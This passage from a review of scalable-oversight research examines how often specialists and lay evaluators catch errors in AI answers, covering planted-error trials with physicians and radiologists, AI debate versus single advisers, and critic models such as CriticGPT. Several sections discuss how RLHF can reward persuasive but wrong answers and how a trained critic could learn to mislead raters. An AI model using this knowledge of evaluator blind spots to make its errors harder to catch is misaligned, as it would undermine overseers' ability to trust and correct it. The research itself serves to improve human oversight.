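Researchers could instead insert one false statement of law into some of the good answers and count how often a professor still preferred the altered answer without flagging the error. This would also work for hypothetical cases, where opposite conclusions can both be defensible but a misquoted rule is still wrong. For policy questions, the best evidence might be how much students learn. Salinas and colleagues propose randomised trials within law courses, and say their own results don't show that students would learn more from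 the models.

They also suggest that law schools could fit small preference models to their professors' choices and use them to steer an AI tutor, an approach they compare with RLHF. The professors would then become training evaluators, and the tutor would be rewarded for any error the professors tended to like. In the same study, a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, could already predict the majority's choices about as reliably as the professor who agreed most with the others. If a law school built such a tutor, marking its answers before and after training would directly test whether training on specialists' approval makes errors harder for specialists to notice.

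### Computer scientists with near and deep expertise

Specialists know some parts of their field better than others. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared how experts judged answers on topics at different distances from their own work. The answers were long reports with citations, written by systems that search the scientific literature. The researchers wanted to know how closely the experts' judgments matched scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to score such reports on computer-science questions.

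The researchers hired five people through Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For the near-expert condition, four of them sorted the benchmark's questions by whether they fell within, near or outside their own area. Each then judged reports on five questions within or near their area, with priority for those within it. For the deep-expert condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged reports on those. Four people took part in both conditions, so differences in personality or general ability can explain little of the contrast between the two conditions.

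For each question, the experts read three reports, marked irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered what they expected, checked the citations for five to eight central claims, and ranked the reports. This took about 90 minutes per question, whereas Wen and colleagues gave their readers three minutes per answer. The table shows how often the expert and the model judge agreed on which of two reports was better, or agreed that the two reports were equal.

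| What they compared | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims that the citations fully support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four measures | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Expert's overall ranking against the model's average score | 65.0% | 57.3% |

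Hwang and colleagues identify the rise in agreement on relevance as the strongest effect of deep expertise. Agreement was 26 of 60 comparisons (43%) without deep expertise and 41 of 75 (55%) with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rank correlation for the same judgments was slightly lower among the deep experts, at 0.23 compared with 0.26.

The two conditions also differed in which systems wrote the reports. The researchers could not get access to one system, Elicit, for the deep-expert condition, so they replaced it. In the main experiment, experts and the model judge had disagreed more about Elicit's reports than about the others, so replacing Elicit could have raised agreement regardless of what the experts knew. The fall in overall agreement is more striking because it happened despite this replacement.

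These percentages compare experts with a model that may itself be wrong, so they don't measure accuracy. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judge resembles a near expert more than a deep expert. If they are right, training a model to maximize such a judge's scores would reward something like near-expert approval, and the trained model could learn errors that only a deep expert would see.

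A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of a difference between the conditions. The researchers took the ten questions from each condition on which the expert and the model had disagreed most, and showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance the two had judged differently. The experts also saw the model's reason if it had given one. They could keep their original verdict, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

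In both conditions, experts kept their own verdict only 15 to 17% of the time. They switched to the model's verdict significantly more often on questions near their expertise, and more often called the difference subjective on questions they had written themselves. The reported p-value of 0.004 understates the uncertainty because it was calculated as if the 151 passages were independent, although they came from at most five people.

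This fits the idea that people who know a subject less well are easier to persuade, but nobody established which verdicts were right. A near expert who switched may have learned something from the model's explanation, and Hwang and colleagues think the explanations sometimes clarified details for people who lacked specific knowledge. Any errors were incidental. The experiment would have needed passages where the model's explanation was known to be wrong to count as evidence that deep expertise protects against misleading answers.

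Another part of the study comes closer to measuring whether experts notice errors. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing checked whether the cited sources supported 80 claims from the reports. They agreed with the model judge on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 claims, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher found the sources did not fully support. Some of these claims were merely confusing. The researchers often had trouble understanding claims from Elicit, and agreement rose to 75% when those were excluded. Still, the specialists were stricter than the model when they had the evidence in front of them and a narrow question to answer.

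The experts were much less consistent when asked which report they preferred. In the main experiment, where the researchers assigned questions at random, two experts who ranked the same reports agreed on only 55% of pairs. Some cared most about whether the citations supported the claims, and others about relevance or coverage. When the comparison included only the best and worst of the six systems, agreement rose to 73%.

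Such disagreement does not necessarily harm training. A reward model fitted to many specialists learns mostly what their preferences have in common, because individual tastes tend to cancel out. But an error that most specialists overlook still affects the reward model, and a low rate of disagreement would not reveal it.

### Errors in answers about the specialists' own work

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists ask a question-answering system about their own papers. The system found relevant passages, and a language model answered from them. The researchers did not deliberately induce any errors in its answers. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience helped the team examine 68 questions and answers and compile a list of 20 kinds of error in seven categories, including invented citations,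 invented technical terms and mistakes in combining several papers. Ten other scientists then tried out the list on answers about their own papers.

In one example, an author identified a specific omission that a developer noted only in general terms. The system was asked how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into regular use. It answered with a place and a year, and added that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The author, a scientist, judged the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main early test, from which the team had learned most about improving the array. The scientist also classed this omission as an error of chronology. The developer, a specialist in language models, noted that the answer lacked detail and crucial information.

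The developer had therefore noticed that something was wrong, but not that the answer misrepresented the order of events. Martin-Boyle and colleagues use this to illustrate how expertise makes error analysis more precise. It is a single case from a team with only one developer, so we can't infer from it how many errors scientists catch that developers miss.

The second group of scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers without help. The list then seemed to help them find problems they had missed, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. They had written the papers in question, so they probably missed these errors because they had not thought to check, rather than because they lacked knowledge. No comparison group reread the answers without the list, so a second look alone might have helped.

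Specialists' consistency also depends on how researchers ask for a judgment. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge answers to 100 patient questions, each answered by a doctor, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. Their agreement on correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences. Rating by sentence took about 460 seconds per answer instead of 240, although rating just three sentences gave similar results to rating six.

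The analysis measured how far the physicians agreed with one another, not how many errors they found, so higher agreement does not mean that they caught more errors. If almost every sentence was correct, physicians who approved everything without reading it would have agreed perfectly. The chance correction that Bologna and colleagues used would not have lowered their score, since it assumes that random raters use every category equally often. The errors were also incidental. The questions concerned general primary care, so the specialists in pathology, radiology and surgery were judging answers outside their own field.

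Agreement on relevance also fell from 0.71 for whole answers to about 0.3 for single sentences, and the physicians said that single sentences were harder to judge when context mattered. An answer can mislead through what it leaves out, as in Liang and colleagues' vacuum cleaner example, where no sentence was clearly false. A doctor who approved such an answer sentence by sentence could miss a problem that reading the whole answer might reveal.

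Reading a whole answer can lead evaluators to judge it by their overall impression. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how people judged several language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. Evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other qualities. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The tasks covered several disciplines, so the results describe a general habit of evaluators, not a weakness of specialists in their own subject.

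### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can know which answers are wrong by planting the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

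Half the physicians received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which version each participant had received, scored each participant's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors planted in three cases |
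|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole difference arose in the other three cases and was twice as large there: about 90% of first-choice diagnoses were correct in the group with unaltered advice, against about 62% in the group with wrong advice. Some physicians in the second group never saw the wrong advice, because only roughly 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the rest did as well as the group with unaltered advice, those who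 consulted it were right only about half the time when the advice was wrong.

These are rough estimates, since physicians who sought advice may have been less sure of themselves to begin with. But the randomised design shows that the planted errors caused the overall drop in performance. Medical qualifications, training in the weaknesses of AI and an average of more than 12 minutes per case did not prevent the drop. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals provides some evidence on this. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, wrong recommendations reduced the professionals' accuracy to significantly below its baseline.

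A successor trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings on 72 physicians who had also been trained to use AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its recommendation for each case. Those who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

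The trial shows that physicians' resistance to wrong advice can change without any change in their medical training. However, the ratings came from three other language models and may have given the physicians information they would not have worked out themselves. The trial does not measure how much harm the errors did, because both groups received the same errors.

Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to catch than the errors a model would learn from training on physicians' approval. A researcher can place an error where it will most damage a diagnosis, but chooses it once, without the repeated feedback that training would give about what physicians tend to miss.

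### How much experience protects

The main results of both trials combine physicians at different career stages, but a study of mammograms (breast X-rays) separated them. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that radiologists classified correctly.

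| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misclassified more than half of these images. The moderately experienced group performed much closer to the inexperienced group than to the very experienced one, so a few years of practice may offer little protection.

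Overall accuracy would have hidden much of this. Someone who copied every suggestion would have caught no errors but still classified 28 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, or 70%. If the table's percentages for correct suggestions apply to those 28, the best group, the very experienced radiologists, scored about the same on the 40, at about 71%, and the inexperienced scored about 62%.

The suggestions here were categories on a scale, without the persuasive text a language model would supply. It is unclear whether an explanation would have made the wrong suggestions more convincing or given the experienced readers something to find fault with.

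A study of skin disease suggests that whether readers detect misleading answers depends on their expertise. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment by researchers at MIT and elsewhere in which non-experts and primary care providers saw medical images and an AI system's prediction, with different kinds of explanation. The non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them. The primary care providers resisted incorrect explanations and did best when given a prediction without an explanation.

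This result is weaker support for the view that expertise protects than it appears, because the two groups had different tasks. The non-experts decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had to list the diseases that might explain an image. The clinicians' harder task may have given them more reason to think for themselves. Zewe also does not say whether the researchers planted the wrong predictions or the system made them unprompted. A better comparison would give both groups the same images and the same wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also supports the view that expertise protects, reporting that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with incorrect AI output.

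The skin study is harder to reconcile with the trial in Pakistan, where wrong advice clearly misled physicians. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, suggests that its clinicians resisted being misled because they already had a diagnosis in mind and checked the AI's explanation against their own training, whereas the non-experts used the explanation to form an opinion. A doctor may think of a diagnosis as soon as they see a photograph of a rash. A written case takes longer to work through, and a physician who opens ChatGPT's recommendation halfway through may not yet have an opinion to compare it with. Neither study tested whether this accounts for the difference, but the skin study found that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

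If the order matters this much, the usual way of collecting RLHF ratings puts specialists at a disadvantage, because raters normally read the model's answers first and don't have to work out their own. A specialist who wrote down a diagnosis, a legal rule or an expected result before reading would have something to check the model's answer against. This would take more of the specialist's time, which is expensive, and would help only with questions the specialist can answer unaided.

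## Evaluators helped by a critic or an opposing argument

Researchers in scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do) look for help that would let an ordinary evaluator catch what a specialist would. The help usually comes from another AI system, which might argue for the opposite answer, suggest facts to check or point to a suspected error. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind current ones, so they are better evidence about how people use such help than about how good it can now be.

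### One adviser or two opponents

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about stories they could not read. Wen and colleagues later trained their task-specific reward model on judgments from this study. Each question had a right option and a tempting wrong one, and language models that had the story argued for them in one of two ways:

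- **Consultancy.** One model defends one option, which is wrong half the time, and answers questions from the judge or from a model standing in for the judge.
- **Debate.** Two copies of a model defend opposite options for three rounds, and each can attack the other's earlier arguments.

A tool compared every quotation with the story and marked the genuine ones, and judges were told to trust only those. Both kinds of transcript were limited to 900 words, so debate did not simply give judges more to read.

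People chose correctly 60% of the time when they had only the question and the options. A single adviser raised this to 78%, and a debate raised it to 88%. In earlier research, people who could read the whole story correctly answered 89% of hard questions from the same collection.

Judges were least accurate when the single adviser defended the wrong option. Since that happened half the time, an overall accuracy of 78% means they accepted between 22% and 44% of the wrong answers. In debates they accepted 12%, although a model still defended each wrong answer. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, and they tended to be underconfident.

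Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model expected to persuade the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell as single advisers became more persuasive and rose as debaters did. The single adviser resembles a model after ordinary RLHF, whose answers win approval without anyone arguing against them. In a debate, persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. An opponent can, for example, quote the lines that a selective argument leaves out, which nobody did for the reader who accepted that the Belphins were aliens.

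Khan and colleagues didn't repeat this test with human judges. An earlier study with human judges, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), compared AI debaters with more skilled human ones and found the same pattern. Judges did better when the debaters were more skilled, but worse when a single adviser was more skilled.

The judges in these experiments could have understood the text but weren't shown it, so the results may not carry over to a lay person judging a debate about surgery. Khan and colleagues also warn that without the quotation tool, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Their judges knew that one of the two options was correct, but someone checking a chatbot's answer can't assume that the alternative is right if the answer is wrong.

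### People who trust a model that is usually right

Khan and colleagues' single adviser was right only half the time. Chatbots are right more often than that, so people have good reason to trust them and may keep doing so when a particular answer is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using models that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

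In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, discussed each one with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read a model's arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
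|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| After talking to the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| The model when asked directly | 75% |

Neither group was more accurate than someone who copied the model's direct answer would have been. Participants answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right, but in only 72 of 192 cases (38%) when it was wrong.

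Even that overstates how many errors they caught. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 were accidents, such as participants apparently entering the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the wrong answers, questioning the model exposed a contradiction or produced useful information.

Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong (Recchia and colleagues report p < 0.001). Each person saw one such question and each group had about 96 people, so the gap must have been more than about 20 percentage points. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it fits another finding that talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about five on average, and by only about three if they had read both arguments.

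The same participants' stated probabilities were less accurate overall, because trusting a model that is right three times out of four scores well. A developer who judged this kind of help by average accuracy or calibration could discard it even though it reduced the false positive rate.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in similar fields. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

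The suggestions did not help. People who had them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for those 12 thought that only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Their scores varied much more, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment.

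Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. This also happened among participants offered $15 for every correct answer. In the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, one participant who had accepted a wrong medical answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Evaluators can reasonably become a little more confident in an answer when a check turns up nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim in the model's argument proves true for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Confirming the claim should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and refuting it should divide them by 4. Over many wrong answers, the average log-odds should fall by 0.14 per claim, because the few large drops outweigh the many small rises. The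 participants' average log-odds rose instead, which suggests that they gave confirming evidence too much weight. However, there were only 12 wrong answers, so misleading websites on a few questions could have contributed to the rise.

In an earlier, more encouraging study from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions, they found that people did best when they asked the model nothing, and worse the longer they talked to it. Recchia's team suspects that people answered on their own when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

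Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers for certain and copies a model that is right on 75% of the rest. Together they score 80%, but the person corrects errors only on questions they could have answered alone and accepts every other wrong answer. Their advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can answer everything the person can.

When their paper appeared, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people overseeing an advanced model did better with a critic or an opposing argument than by reading the model's preferred answer and its argument for it. Khan and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because the single adviser in their study was assigned an answer to defend.

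### Errors that specialists have marked

An evaluator can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, such as an error that a critic made up. This still counts as a correct verdict, but the same reasoning could lead the evaluator to reject a right answer. To tell whether the evaluator's reason was good, researchers need wrong answers in which someone has identified the actual error.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assembled such answers in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, mostly with specialists checking them. The programming set shows that a correct verdict can come with a faulty explanation, so checking verdicts alone is not enough. GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on whether each of 648 programs worked, but programmers found problems in 323 of the arguments. This isn't GPT-4's normal error rate, because the researchers had steered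 it towards a verdict in many cases.

The medical set also contains evidence about specialists who see a model's answer first. The researchers chose 319 exam questions that were hard for GPT-4, which answered 255 of them incorrectly. Two clinicians judged each answer. One judged every answer, and the other came from a pool of nine. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

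The first clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 63% of the questions, and the clinicians in the pool agreed with it on 54%. GPT-4 was right on only 64 questions, so the first clinician must have accepted at least 54% of its wrong answers, and the pool at least 42%. These figures depend on the exam's answer key, which neither clinician matched on 97 questions. Some of those disagreements may come from errors in the key or differences between British and American practice.

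Before the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of the set. The first clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, while the pool's stayed at 54%. Clinicians relying on the 20% figure alone would have rejected most of the answers. They may have judged each answer on its merits and found it convincing, in which case a general warning did little to help them identify the wrong ones.

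Having specialists mark errors is expensive. In the law, surgery and Lojban sets, specialists reviewed 4,843 sentences one by one and disagreed on 18% of them. The 2026 conference version of *FindTheFlaws* added newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It measured how well the models found the errors, not whether their critiques helped people find them.

### Programmers with a model critic

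In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics with contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. They reviewed short programs by ChatGPT, spent about 50 minutes on each, and could run the code. Other contractors had planted subtle bugs in some of the programs.

The critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to comment on specific lines of an answer. It caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did alone, as did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' misses mainly to shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), then to the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right, a specialist would have overcome only part of the disadvantage.

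Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and about as thorough as the critic's own. They often deleted comments and less often added them, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's, though still more than those of unaided people.

Invented bugs are hard to avoid, because critics that made more claims also caught more real errors. They matter more when more of the programs are sound. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 programs in 100 are faulty, and a critic flags 8 of these and a fifth of the sound ones. A reviewer who believed every flag would stop 8 faulty programs and reject 18 sound ones. The main tests by McAleese and colleagues used only programs with known bugs, so they don't measure how often a reviewer helped by a critic would reject a sound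 one.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with its critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had rated flawless. The comparison is slightly unfair because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers, and some reviewers may have believed a mistaken critique. Still, it suggests that the contractors whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT had approved many errors that they would have caught with a critic's help.

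A model can also help evaluators by making an answer easier to check. Wen and colleagues had a model split faulty contest programs into simpler pieces. With this help, non-experts repaired about as many programs as experts who had the originals. The help made the most difference on problems that took a non-expert more than 40 minutes, and very little on those that took less than 25. Experts gained just as much from it, so expertise still mattered. The study measured repairs of programs that the programmers knew from the start were faulty, so it doesn't show how many faulty programs they would have approved.

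### Which kinds of help expose errors

The best evidence for a lower false positive rate comes from help that gives people a reason to reject the answer. A debate opponent gives them one with quotations that a tool has verified, and a critic does so by pointing to a line of code that the reviewer can run. Reading arguments for both options probably also gives people a reason, though less reliably. Suggestions for research and extra time to search did not, at least for people without knowledge of the field. People could still look for support for an answer they already believed, and this help mostly made them more confident in it.

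This also suggests that critics and specialists could complement each other. A critic can point out errors that a specialist would have missed, and the specialist is better able to recognize when a critique is wrong. In the experiments with contractors, people rejected some false critiques, but none of these studies compared specialists and non-specialists who received the same true and false critiques.

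Like the model it criticises, a critic can learn to mislead evaluators if it is trained on their approval. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF on contractors' ratings of its critiques, so a critique could earn reward by sounding convincing even if it was wrong. Planting bugs in the code limited this problem, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The raters knew about at least one real error and could see which critiques had found it, but they had no such reference for the other problems that a critique alleged.

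McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce biases into the ratings. If thousands of raters use the same critic, they will tend to miss the same errors, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward those errors. The researchers lacked the resources to train one model on ratings made with the critic and another on ratings made without it, so they don't know whether the critic would have made the final model less misleading.

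People are also poor judges of which help will work. Wen and colleagues asked programmers to predict which of two ways of splitting a program would make it easier to repair, and the programmers were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples of how earlier repairs had gone. A helper trained on the programmers' predictions would have learned nothing useful. Wen and colleagues instead chose their examples by how quickly and completely people had repaired the programs, which a helper can't improve just by seeming helpful.
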